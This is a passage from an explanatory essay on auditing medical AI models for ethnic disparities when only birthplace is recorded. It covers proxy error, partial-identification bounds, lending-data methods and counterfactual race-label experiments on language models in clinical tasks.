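| All other ethnic groups | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Total | 48.6 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

Suppose an auditor knows only where people were born and counts everyone born abroad as a member of a minority. The auditor will miss 4.4 million of the 11 million people in minorities, or 40%, because they were born in the UK. About one in eight of the people the auditor counts will be White British. Some of them, like the invented man from Algiers, were born while their parents happened to be abroad.

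Birthplace is a worse proxy if the auditor is interested in people who are not White, because Irish and Polish immigrants then count as part of the majority. By the same calculation, nearly half of the people born abroad were White, and nearly half of the people who were not White were born in the UK. Birthplace would miss about 1.8 million of the 4.2 million Asian residents.

Knowing where people were born, not just that they were born abroad, helps only partly. Most residents born in India described themselves as Indian. But about 12% of the Indian group were born in Africa, so a form that records only continents would put them in the same category as immigrants from Nigeria.

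These figures are fifteen years old. The Office for National Statistics' *International migration, England and Wales* (2022) shows that the share of residents born abroad rose from 13.4% in 2011 to 16.8% in 2021, so the totals have changed. The Office for National Statistics' *Country of birth by ethnic group* gives 2021 figures, but it puts all Asian groups in one category and all Black groups in another, which would hide large differences within each category.

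### What researchers concede

Researchers who use birthplace as a proxy for ethnicity usually know its limits. In *Does Ethnicity Affect Where People with Cancer Die?*, Koffman, Ho and colleagues (2014) studied 93,375 people aged 65 or over who died of cancer in London between 2001 and 2010. Death registration did not record ethnicity, so they used country of birth, which they describe as a pragmatic proxy that covers only first-generation migrants. They considered hospital records, but earlier checks had found that ethnicity was missing for 23% to 32% of patients.

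The study excluded people under 65 so that few members of minorities in its sample would have been born in the UK. This was sensible, but it doesn't prevent the opposite error, because a Londoner of that age who was born in Delhi or Nairobi might have been the child of a British colonial official.

After adjustment for age, deprivation, type of cancer and other factors, people born in Asia were 27% less likely than people born in the UK to die in a hospice and 12% more likely to die in hospital. Koffman and colleagues accept that country of birth is open to criticism as a proxy. They had to merge countries with few deaths into larger regions, which they call artificial groupings that mix different cultures and religions.

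An earlier study of cancer deaths in South East England used recorded ethnicity and found that Black African, Black Caribbean and Chinese patients were less likely to die at home. Koffman and colleagues found this only for people born in the Caribbean. The difference may be due to the choice of label or to missing ethnicity records, which affected a third of patients in the earlier study.

In the Norwegian study of gambling disorder, Aarestad and colleagues concede that country of birth is a very rough proxy with no connection to how people define themselves, and that asking patients about their own ethnicity would have been better. In their main result, they report that after full adjustment ethnic minorities were more likely than people born in Norway to have the diagnosis, with odds up to 3.2 times as high. The highest odds were for people born in the other Nordic countries. Few readers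 would think of Danes and Swedes when they read that ethnicity is a risk factor, and some people in that group may have had Norwegian parents.

### Why the mismatch grows with each generation

Birthplace identifies migrants but not their descendants. Suppose a thousand people move to a new country, where they have a thousand children and later a thousand grandchildren, and all three generations describe themselves as members of the same ethnic group. Birthplace identifies everyone in the group at first, half once the children are born, and a third once the grandchildren are born. When the last migrant dies, it identifies nobody. Recording the parents' birthplace delays this by one generation.

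Recent migration reduces the mismatch between country of birth and ethnic group, so the size of the mismatch depends on a group's history. In 2011, 60% of Black Caribbean residents of England and Wales were born in the UK, compared with 33% of Black African residents, whose communities have grown more through recent migration. *Ethnic minorities*, a guide from Scotland's public health observatory (ScotPHO), describes country of birth as more useful when most members of minorities are first-generation immigrants, but increasingly unreliable as a proxy for ethnic group.

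Age matters for the same reason. Birthplace may be an acceptable proxy for ethnic group on a geriatric ward, where many minority patients migrated as adults, but almost useless on a children's ward in the same hospital.

The thousand migrants' descendants would not all describe themselves the same way, because some would have parents from different groups. The Office for National Statistics (2015) notes that people in the Mixed groups are much younger than people in some other groups and are probably often the children of relationships formed since post-war immigration. It also notes that 80% were born in the UK, so birthplace doesn't identify most of them. Their recorded ethnicity is also unreliable. Among people whose NHS record gives one of the Mixed categories, at least a quarter gave a different answer in the 2021 census. Neither label works well for this group, which is likely to grow.

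### Uneven errors and the wrong measure

The table below compares the two kinds of error for some English categories. The middle column shows how far an auditor can trust the label in a health record. The last column shows how many members of the group an auditor with only birthplace data could not tell apart from other UK-born people.

| Ethnic group | People with this label in NHS records who gave the same answer in the 2021 census | Members of the group born in the UK, 2011 |
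|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi | At least 93% | 52% |
| Pakistani | At least 87% | 56% |
| Indian | At least 83% | 43% |
| Chinese | At least 80% | 24% |
| Black African | 70–86% | 33% |
| Black Caribbean | 70–86% | 60% |
| Other Black | At most 19% | 68% |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | At most 6% | 88% |

Recorded ethnicity is quite accurate for some groups and nearly worthless for others, so an overall agreement rate is a poor guide to whether a particular comparison is sound. Birthplace should be more reliable because it has one correct answer, which does not change with the setting or the person asking. Norway's register has complete records of it from 1964, whereas English hospitals lack a usable ethnicity for about a fifth of patients. Even so, Koffman and colleagues had to drop all the deaths from 2006 because a coding change had made it impossible to extract country of birth reliably.

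Even if every hospital in England recorded birthplace perfectly, it would not measure ethnicity, because more than half of Pakistani patients would be grouped with the White British majority as born in the UK. Birthplace also does not show who is foreign in any other sense. According to the Office for National Statistics, 43% of foreign-born residents of England and Wales held a UK passport in 2021, and some had been British from birth.

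Which label is better therefore depends on the group. To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about Pakistani patients, an auditor in England should use the ethnicity in GP records. For Polish patients, birthplace would be better, because their ethnic category, "Other White", also includes people from France, Australia and the United States.

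## What a gap by birthplace says about a gap by ethnicity

An auditor who knows only where patients were born may want to find out whether a model makes more mistakes about an ethnic minority. The gap by birthplace is a poor substitute for the gap by ethnicity. It can be smaller, larger or in the opposite direction, depending on why the model makes its mistakes, and the auditor can't determine the reason from birthplace data alone.

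In an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 120 of the 200 born abroad (60%) and 80 of the 800 born in the country (10%) belong to the minority. The auditor knows these proportions from a census, but not which patients belong to the minority. The table gives the model's error rates in three possible scenarios. A gap is positive when the error rate is higher for patients born abroad (birthplace) or for the minority (ethnicity).

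| | Patients | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, minority | 120 | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| Born abroad, not minority | 80 | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Native-born, minority | 80 | 20% | 11% | 28% |
| Native-born, not minority | 720 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Gap by birthplace (points) | | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gap by ethnicity (points) | | 10 | 2.5 | 9 |

### One gap, two possible causes

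In World A, errors depend only on ethnicity. The model is wrong about 20% of minority patients and 10% of everyone else, wherever they were born. The error rate in either birthplace group is therefore 10% plus 10 points multiplied by the minority's share of that group. This comes to 16% for patients born abroad (10 + 10 × 0.6) and 11% for the native-born (10 + 10 × 0.1). When the auditor subtracts one from the other, the common 10% disappears:

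gap by birthplace = gap by ethnicity × [P(E=1|G=1) − P(E=1|G=0)]

E=1 means that a patient belongs to the minority and G=1 means that the patient was born abroad, so P(E=1|G=1) is the share of patients born abroad who belong to the minority. The bracket equals 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, so the birthplace gap is half the ethnic gap. An auditor who was sure of being in World A could double the birthplace gap to get the ethnic gap.

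The bracket would equal 1 only if everyone born abroad belonged to the minority and nobody born in the country did. It shrinks as more of the minority are native-born. If the minority made up 40% of native-born patients instead of 10%, the bracket would be 0.2, and the same ethnic gap of 10 points would produce a birthplace gap of 2 points. An unchanged model could therefore seem to become fairer over a generation.

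In World B, errors depend only on birthplace. Perhaps the model struggles with notes taken through an interpreter, or with medical histories that begin in another country. It is wrong about 16% of patients born abroad and 11% of the native-born, whatever their ethnicity. Minority patients still fare slightly worse, because more of them were born abroad, and the formula is the mirror image of the first:

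gap by ethnicity = gap by birthplace × [P(G=1|E=1) − P(G=1|E=0)]

Of the 200 minority patients, 60% were born abroad, compared with 10% of the other 800. The difference between these shares is again 0.5, so the ethnic gap is 2.5 points (14% against 11.5%).

The auditor sees 16% and 11% in both worlds. Auditing more patients would make those figures more precise but would not help distinguish a 10-point ethnic gap from a 2.5-point one. The hospital would also need different remedies, because better handling of interpreted notes would close the gap in World B but might do nothing in World A.

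Both causes may operate at once. If being born abroad adds 3 points to the error rate for a patient and belonging to the minority adds 4, the birthplace gap is again 5 points and the ethnic gap is 5.5.

### A gap that birthplace hides completely

In World C, the model is wrong about 28% of native-born minority patients, 13% of minority patients born abroad and 10% of everyone else. This could happen if staff take a full history from patients who are obviously from another country but write shorter notes about native-born patients from the same minority. The error rate is 11.8% in both birthplace groups, so an audit by birthplace finds no gap, but the ethnic gap is 9 points (19% for minority patients against 10% for everyone else).

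Patients like the invented woman from Lyon have the worst results. An audit by birthplace puts them in a group of 800 patients, nine out of ten of whom belong to the majority, so their errors barely raise the group's average. The smaller excess of errors among minority patients born abroad raises the other group's average by the same amount.

The two effects in World C cancel exactly by design, but the logical point is general. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, a 2026 paper on fairness in prediction, proves by counterexample that a model can be fair with respect to a proxy but unfair with respect to the attribute the proxy replaces. The paper suggests that this result may be folklore, since researchers seem to have relied on it without writing down a proof.

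### What lenders' data show

Much of the research on this problem comes from American lending. US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, but outside mortgage lending it generally also prohibits them from asking about race. Regulators and researchers therefore estimate borrowers' race, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, based on how common their surname is in that group and where the group's members live.

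Researchers can use these probabilities in two ways. They can assign each person to the most likely group, much as an auditor does when treating everyone born abroad as a member of the minority. Or they can weight each person by the probabilities, so that someone with a 60% probability of belonging to the minority counts as 0.6 of a minority patient and 0.4 of a non-minority patient. In the invented hospital, the first method gives an ethnic gap of 5 points and the second gives 2.5 points. The 2.5-point estimate is correct in World B but far too low in World A.

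Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method fails. In their first example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one of the same size. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one. The true difference in approval rates is 40 points, but an analyst who assigns everyone to the main group in their neighbourhood finds a difference of 100 points. This is an extreme case of World B, and the mirror formula gives the true difference: 100 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 40.

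They also showed that the weighted estimate is biased only by the association between group and outcome that remains among people with the same proxy value. If minority patients have a higher error rate than other patients born in the same place, weighting understates the ethnic gap. In World A, it would put the minority's error rate at 14% when it is actually 20%, and everyone else's at 11.5% when it is actually 10%.

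Mortgage records include applicants' self-reported race, so Chen and colleagues could test both methods on about 17 million applications, using only neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Assigning people to groups overstated the racial gaps in approval, and weighting understated them. When the researchers required a probability of 90% instead of 50% to assign someone to a group, the share of applicants they could not classify rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement tended to grow.

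In insurance data, the two causes had opposite effects. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. The public voter register includes the voters' own answers on race. Those who answered Black faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than those who answered White. When the researchers estimated race from names and addresses, about a quarter of the people they labelled Black had given a different answer.

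If those mistakes had only mixed the groups, as in World A, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71, but with the estimated labels it was $3.42. Premiums in this data set depended directly on ZIP code, and so did the labels. People wrongly labelled Black presumably tended to live in areas with higher premiums. Both the mixing and the direct effect of place can also occur with birthplace, so an auditor can't assume that a proxy will understate the gap.

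### Choosing between World A and World B

An auditor who wants a single figure must make an assumption about the cause. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main options. The weighted estimate assumes that race makes no difference among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics, as in World B. The researchers' alternative assumes that surname makes no difference among people of the same race who live in the same area and share the other recorded characteristics, which is closer to World A.

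They tested both on party registration in North Carolina. The share registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between White and Black voters. The weighted estimate of this gap was 24.1 points, and their method's estimate was 48.5. A later paper on the same family of methods, *ℓBISG* (2026), also describes the alternative assumption as more credible in many cases.

This doesn't mean that an auditor with birthplace data should choose World A. White voters called Smith and White voters called Thomas in one area plausibly have similar politics, but it is less plausible that a model handles a newcomer's notes as well as those of a native-born patient from the same ethnic group. McCartan and colleagues warn that an immigrant's country of origin can violate their assumption. One response is to leave out of the proxy anything likely to affect the outcome directly. *Principled Frequentist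 Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, a 2025 paper, does this by estimating race from surname without address. For a language model, even surnames are safe to use in the proxy only if the hospital removes them from the notes, since the model might react to them.

Another argument for World B applies specifically to algorithms. If the proxy includes everything an algorithm uses, ethnicity can't affect its output in any other way, and weighting is correct. A model that reads only a patient's note has no other source of information about ethnicity, so the proxy would have to be the whole note, not just birthplace. The auditor would also need to know how likely each note is to belong to a minority patient.

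Even then, the argument applies to the model's answers, not its errors. Two patients with identical notes may have different illnesses, for instance because staff recorded one patient's symptoms less fully. The model would give both patients the same advice, which would be wrong for only one of them.

### Bounds that need no assumption

The auditor can work out which ethnic gaps are compatible with the data instead of assuming a single scenario. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that more than one gap is compatible unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome. They also gave formulas for the full range of compatible gaps.

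In the invented hospital, the range follows from simple counting. With error rates of 16% and 11%, the model makes 32 errors about patients born abroad and 88 about the native-born, or 120 in all. The only unknown is how many of the 120 concern minority patients. Call that number m. Since there are 200 minority patients and 800 others,

gap by ethnicity = m/200 − (120 − m)/800

The gap is 10 points in World A, where m is 40, and 2.5 points in World B, where m is 28. Each error that is about a minority patient instead of someone else raises the gap by 0.625 points.

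In each birthplace group, the number of errors about minority patients cannot exceed the group's total errors or its number of minority patients. All 32 errors about patients born abroad could concern the minority, since 120 of those patients belong to it. Among native-born patients, at most 80 of the 88 errors could, since only 80 of those patients belong to it. The largest possible m is therefore 112. The model would then be wrong about 56% of the minority and 1% of everyone else, a gap of 55 points.

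At the other extreme, all 120 errors could concern the majority, since each group includes enough majority members to account for all of its errors. The model would then be wrong about none of the minority and 15% of the majority, a gap of −15 points.

The ethnic gap could therefore be anywhere from −15 to +55 points. Few people would believe either extreme. The upper one requires the model to be wrong about every native-born minority patient and right about every majority patient born abroad, but the data don't rule it out. An audit that finds no birthplace gap is hardly more reassuring, because the error rates in World C allow any ethnic gap from about −15 to +50 points.

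This uncertainty is separate from the margin of error. With 1,000 patients, chance alone could move the 5-point birthplace gap by about 5.5 points in either direction. With 100,000 patients, that margin would fall to about half a point, but the range for the ethnic gap would still be about 70 points wide.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows what share of the included patients belong to the minority. If an error means failing to identify someone who needed a bed, only patients who needed one should count, and a census doesn't show how many of them belonged to the minority. Kallus and colleagues also give formulas for this case, but the missing information can only widen the range.

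In their own tests, how informative the ranges were depended on the proxy. They used county and income to estimate race for 14,903 mortgage applications. Every range contained the true gap but also zero, so none could establish that a gap existed. They then used data on 4,891 patients to test an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The proxies included two genes that predict both race and the right dose. These ranges showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose correctly for Asian patients than for others, but didn't show which way the gap between Black and White patients ran. Birthplace is unlikely to predict either ethnicity or a model's errors as well as those genes predicted race and dose.

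### What extra data would narrow the range

More detail about origins helps because it divides patients into groups that are mostly minority or mostly majority. Suppose the auditor of the invented hospital learns where the native-born patients' parents were born. Of the 100 patients with parents born abroad, 70 belong to the minority, and the model is wrong about 17 of the 100. Of the other 700, only 10 belong to the minority, and the model is wrong about 71 of the 700. At most 27 of the errors about native-born patients (17 + 10) can now involve minority patients, down from 80. The top of the range falls from +55 to +22 points.

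The bottom of the range doesn't move, because the majority patients in each group could still account for all the errors. To raise it, the auditor needs a group with more errors than majority patients. Grouping patients by country of birth might produce one. Suppose 120 of the patients born abroad come from countries where nearly everyone belongs to the minority. Only 10 of these patients belong to the majority, and the model is wrong about 23 of the 120. At least 13 of those errors must then concern minority patients, which raises the bottom of the range from −15 to −7.

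| What the auditor has | Possible ethnic gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Whether each patient was born abroad | −15 to +55 |
| The same, and whether parents were born abroad | −15 to +22 |
| The same, and country of birth | −7 to +22 |
| Only whether born abroad, with the assumption below | 2.5 to 10 |

Even detailed data on origins may therefore not show the direction of the gap. A weak assumption can narrow the range much further. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) needed such an assumption in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* because the US tax authority doesn't record race, and the bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not show whether it audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

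Their approach would require two conditions in the hospital. Both among patients born abroad and among the native-born, minority patients must on average have at least as many errors as others. Within each ethnic group, patients born abroad must on average have at least as many errors as the native-born. If both conditions hold, the true ethnic gap lies between 2.5 points (the answer for World B) and 10 points (the answer for World A), and the auditor needn't decide whether ethnicity or birthplace matters more.

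World C violates the second condition, because minority patients born abroad have fewer errors than native-born ones. The method would put the ethnic gap at exactly zero instead of 9 points. The auditor therefore needs some patients whose ethnicity is known to check the conditions. The tax researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records and found that both conditions held there. They concluded that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

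*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to differences in error rates. In tests on voter data, a small sample of voters whose race was known gave bounds up to 5.5 times as tight as those from earlier methods.

A hospital could also ask patients directly whether they belong to the minority. A random sample of 200 would include only about 40 members of the minority, and in World A the margin of error on the ethnic gap would be about 13 points either way. Asking the 120 patients the model was wrong about would be more efficient, since the only unknown is how many of them belong to the minority. About 40 would say yes in World A and about 28 in World B.

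This shortcut requires accurate figures for the minority's share of all patients, and answers from nearly everyone asked. If 36 of the 120 declined, the range would still be 22.5 points wide. An auditor who asked about perceived ethnicity instead would also need figures on perceived ethnicity for the whole hospital.

### How a label such as "Africa" averages away opposite gaps

The continent labels in some French studies can hide gaps between countries completely, because opposite gaps can cancel out. In an invented example, a model is wrong about 10% of patients born in France, 16% of those born in Senegal and 4% of those born in Tunisia. A hospital has 100 patients from each of the two African countries but records only their continent of birth. The model's error rate for "Africa" is then 10%, the same as for France, so the audit finds no gap, even though the rates for Senegal and Tunisia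 each differ from the French rate by 6 percentage points.

The gap for a region is the average of its countries' gaps, weighted by the number of patients from each, so it depends on the hospital's mix of patients as well as on the model. With 150 patients from Senegal and 50 from Tunisia, the same model would have an error rate of 13% for "Africa", a gap of 3 points against African patients. If the numbers were reversed, the gap would be 3 points in their favour. Three hospitals could therefore reach three different conclusions about the same model, even if each calculated the gap correctly.

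Studies of medical imaging suggest that recorded labels often miss the patients for whom a model works worst. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to find groups of similar chest X-rays. A diagnostic model was right about 90% of the time in most groups but less than 60% of the time in some. Sorting patients by recorded characteristics did not reveal the low-accuracy groups.

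*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found a similar spread, from 61% to 92%, though some of it may reflect how common the disease was in each group. This only indirectly supports dividing "Africa" into countries. In the 2025 study, the groups the algorithm found followed visual features of the images and did not match patients' ethnicity, sex or age.

Finer labels also leave fewer patients in each group. In one American database of intensive-care patients, the whole "Asian" category contains 522 people, of whom 49 died (*Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance*, 2026). Dividing those deaths among six or more countries of origin would leave too few per country for most comparisons.

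An auditor can still check whether small groups are safe to merge by comparing them first. With 100 patients from Senegal, a 6-point gap from the French rate could easily be due to chance. The 12-point difference between the Senegalese and Tunisian patients probably could not, so an auditor who found it would have good reason to keep the two groups separate.

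## Experiments that change a patient's race or ethnicity in the prompt

An auditor whose records contain only birthplaces can still run a counterfactual test of how changing a patient's ethnic label affects a model's output, because the patients can be invented. The auditor assigns each patient's ethnicity, so there is no doubt about whether it was recorded correctly. But the test doesn't measure how real members of the group fare.

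### How a label test works

Young and Matthews (2026), for example, in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used 50 cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, an earlier project on the same subject. Each case describes a patient in pain and asks whether to offer an opioid and, if so, whether the dose should be low or high. The researchers changed only the patient's race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), sex and pronouns, which gave eight versions of each case. They put each version to a model three times and also asked it to rate the pain from 0 to 10. For each case, they subtracted the answers for the White man from the answers for each of the other seven patients, and then averaged the differences.

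The average measures how much the label changes this model's answers to these cases, which can differ greatly from the performance gap in a hospital. In World C of the invented hospital, the model made more mistakes about native-born minority patients because staff wrote shorter notes about them. A label test would miss this problem because the auditor gives every patient the same note. A model whose answers change a lot when the prompt includes the word "Black" may also do little harm in practice because, as Young and Matthews concede, real notes seldom introduce a patient as "a 38-year-old Black woman".

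The test also doesn't show which answer is right. If a model offers opioids to more Black patients than White patients, it treats the two groups differently, but Black patients get better care only if the extra patients needed the drug.

The choice of cases can decide the result. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the four models copied it every time. The researchers removed the rating because both models would have given the same number whatever the patient's label, which would have made them look perfectly fair.

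### Answers that change when nothing else does

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor of clinical agents, meaning how much their decisions vary when nothing in the input changes. These agents are models that work through a case in several steps, from triage to prescription. The main model was run ten times on each of 16 invented cases. On average, two runs of the same case differed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor maker predicted it.

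Many published figures are hard to interpret unless we know how often a model's answers change when no new details are added to the prompt. Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), whose work Young and Matthews describe, found that adding demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. That would be a large effect in the most consistent model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, but the least consistent one changed more than 20.3% of its answers with no new details.

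Comparing the two percentages is still not enough. For a yes-or-no decision about a single case, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected share of changed answers = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

The auditor wants to find the difference in probability, but the formula squares it, so even a large difference adds few changed answers. Suppose a model never orders a scan in 75 of 100 cases. In each of the other 25, it orders one 10% of the time if the patient is White and 30% of the time if the patient is Black. Black patients then get three times as many scans, 7.5 per 100 cases against 2.5. Yet changing the label changes only 8.5 answers in 100, while rerunning the same prompts changes 7.5 (the average of 4.5 for the White version and 10.5 for the Black one). A result that looks like almost no effect, such as 9 changes in 100 against a floor of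 8, can therefore hide a large one.

The auditor can find the effect by counting the changes in each direction. With 1,000 such cases, about 68 patients would gain a scan and about 18 would lose one when the label changed from White to Black, whereas noise alone would produce roughly equal numbers. This method, known as McNemar's test, needs only one run of each version, though it can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different cases.

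Measuring chance disagreement on only one version of the prompt can also mislead. Suppose a model admits a patient 60% of the time with one label and 80% of the time with the other. Two runs with the first label disagree 48% of the time, but two runs with different labels disagree only 44% of the time. Changing the label therefore seems to have less effect than chance, even though it raises the admission rate by 20 percentage points.

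Random seeds can mislead an auditor in a similar way. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so using the same seed for both versions of a prompt removes some of the noise. In the pain audit, ministral-3 changed its opioid decision in 7.6% of same-seed comparisons between labels, well below its floor of 17.1%. But the floor came from runs with different seeds. When Young and Matthews also compared the labels across different seeds, the decision changed in 18.8% of comparisons.

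Turning off random sampling reduces the noise. It eliminated the noise in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but not in one they reached through an online service. Turning off sampling also changes what the auditor is testing, so if the hospital's system uses sampling, the audit should too.

### From invented patients to label tests

In part of *Assessing the Potential of GPT-4*, the best-known early study of race and language models in medicine, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked the model to invent patients with particular diseases instead of changing a patient's race in the prompt. They compared the invented patients with US statistics. For 12 of 18 diseases, the share of patients from at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

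Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with two models that write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini was as far off for 14 of the 18 diseases, and DeepSeek-R1 for 16. Both made too many of the invented patients Black, by a median of 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning justified its choices with claims that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but included no figures.

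These results show that the models exaggerate links between diseases and groups. That could distort a diagnosis, but the method doesn't test this. A model might make most of its invented sarcoidosis patients Black and still recognise sarcoidosis in a White patient. To find out, a researcher has to give the model the same patient description with different labels.

### Pain, HIV and emergency care

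The pain audit found almost no effect. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning switched on and off. Seven of the configurations answered only six cases, all written by the researchers. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician-written cases, the largest difference in a pain rating was 0.17 points out of 10.

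Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied to each model separately. In all six, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or was offered an opioid more often than the White man. For instance, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to the White man.

A hospital's choice of model would have affected a patient's dose far more than the patient's race. One model recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. Even a single model recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when it ran at higher numerical precision through an online service than when it ran as a compressed local copy, so an audit of one installation may not apply to another.

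The audit has three limitations. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the clinician-written cases offered opioids to the White man at least 95% of the time, so they could not offer them much more often to anyone else. The reference answer to every clinician-written case was to offer a low dose, so the test couldn't show whether a model withholds opioids from patients who should not get them. The commercial models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones might behave differently.

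Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, found no clear effect either. They gave four models data from 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients and asked for discharge instructions, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity between African American, Asian, Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White. They compared the texts' tone, reading difficulty, vocabulary and mentions of named people, places and things. Only the mentions differed significantly across groups, and only for GPT-4. No two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

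In a much larger study in *Nature Medicine*, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different social labels. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for others. They also recommended more advanced imaging for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

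The same research group later tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using the same four questions. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) reported no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. These results still show only how models respond to labels in written cases. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Mount Sinai's account of the *Nature Medicine* study, describes hospital pilots as a next step to measure the models' effect in practice.

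### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they appear to. The most striking result in the emergency study concerns LGBTQIA+ patients, whom the pain and HIV studies did not include. For Black patients, the emergency study and the pain audit both point towards more intervention, differing mainly in how much. More intervention can also be harmful, since a patient with chest pain gains nothing from an unnecessary psychiatric assessment.

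The noise floor is unlikely to explain the large effects in the emergency study. Noise changes answers in both directions, so over 1,000 cases it should mostly cancel out. It is very unlikely to make one group six times as likely as others to get a mental health assessment. The team also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly point out that totals can stay the same while many individual answers change, but the emergency study's conclusions are about totals.

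Noise is more likely to explain missed effects. Hanna and colleagues had one text per label for each encounter and did not measure a noise floor. They acknowledge that 100 encounters may have been too few to reveal subtle differences. In the pain audit, the ratings were steady enough to rule out effects much larger than a quarter of a point on the clinician-written cases. Opioid decisions were less steady, and in some models the audit could not rule out a difference of about 15 percentage points.

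The task probably matters more than noise. In the pain audit, the clinical case explained at least 79% of the variation in each model's ratings, so the label could have had only a small influence. Whether someone in an emergency department needs a mental health assessment is often less clear, so a stereotype can more easily affect the decision.

The findings also depend on what researchers measure. Hanna and colleagues measured tone and reading difficulty, so they would have recorded no difference between two sets of discharge instructions that matched on both, even if one recommended a check-up in a week and the other in three months. In another triage study, which Young and Matthews cite, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) judged changes in priority against what had happened to the patients. Mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes, but race, language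 and insurance did not.

Wording seems to have a smaller effect, at least on pain ratings. In Young and Matthews, 15 of 17 configurations gave Black patients slightly higher pain ratings than White patients when the prompt stated the patient's race, and 12 did when only a name suggested it. The researchers suspect that training has made models more careful when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this. They also required short answers in a fixed format, which may have suppressed differences that would appear in longer text.

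Given the GPT-5 result, newer models are not a sufficient explanation. The simplest way to find the explanation would be to ask the same models both the emergency and the pain questions, which none of these teams did.

### One word, several assumptions

A more basic objection is that changing one word may change several attributes at once. In training text, "Algerian" appears alongside discussions of migration, religion, housing and low-paid work. Replacing "French" with "Algerian" may therefore change the income, first language and time in the country that the model associates with the patient. If the model's answer changes, the auditor can't tell which of these associations was responsible.

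It is also unclear who the patient in the other version is supposed to be. If the invented woman from Lyon had been born to parents from Brittany, she would probably have had a different name, and perhaps a different school, neighbourhood and experience of doctors. It may not be coherent to imagine someone with the same life but a different ethnicity. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept this limit and describe their test as checking whether the model reacts to a string of words, not what would have happened to the same person with another ethnicity.

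The natural reply is that the model's reasons make no difference to the patient. Suppose a model recommends a weaker painkiller for a broken leg because "Algerian" suggests that the patient is poor or speaks little French. The woman from Lyon speaks perfect French and is in just as much pain, but she receives worse care because of the label. When care should not depend on a label at all, changing it in response to the label is itself a harm, even if the model's underlying prejudice is against poor people.

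This reply works for a broken leg but not for a persistent cough, since a patient who recently arrived from a country where tuberculosis is common should get a different test. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore list in advance the combinations of label and decision that have a clinical reason to differ, and exclude them from any claim of bias. As a check, Young and Matthews left out their most doubtful case, a sickle-cell crisis, and their conclusions did not change.

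The reply shows that something is wrong, but "ethnic bias" may not be the right name for it. If the model is reacting to an assumption that the patient migrated recently, it may treat a newcomer from Poland just as badly, and an audit by ethnicity could miss this.

An auditor can investigate by adding the missing facts to both versions, such as that the patient was born in Lyon, speaks French as a first language and works as an accountant. If the difference disappears, the label was probably a proxy for one of those facts. If it remains, the model is reacting to something else about the label. However, few real notes contain so much detail, so the result may be less informative about the model's behaviour in a hospital.

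### Ethnic labels that name places

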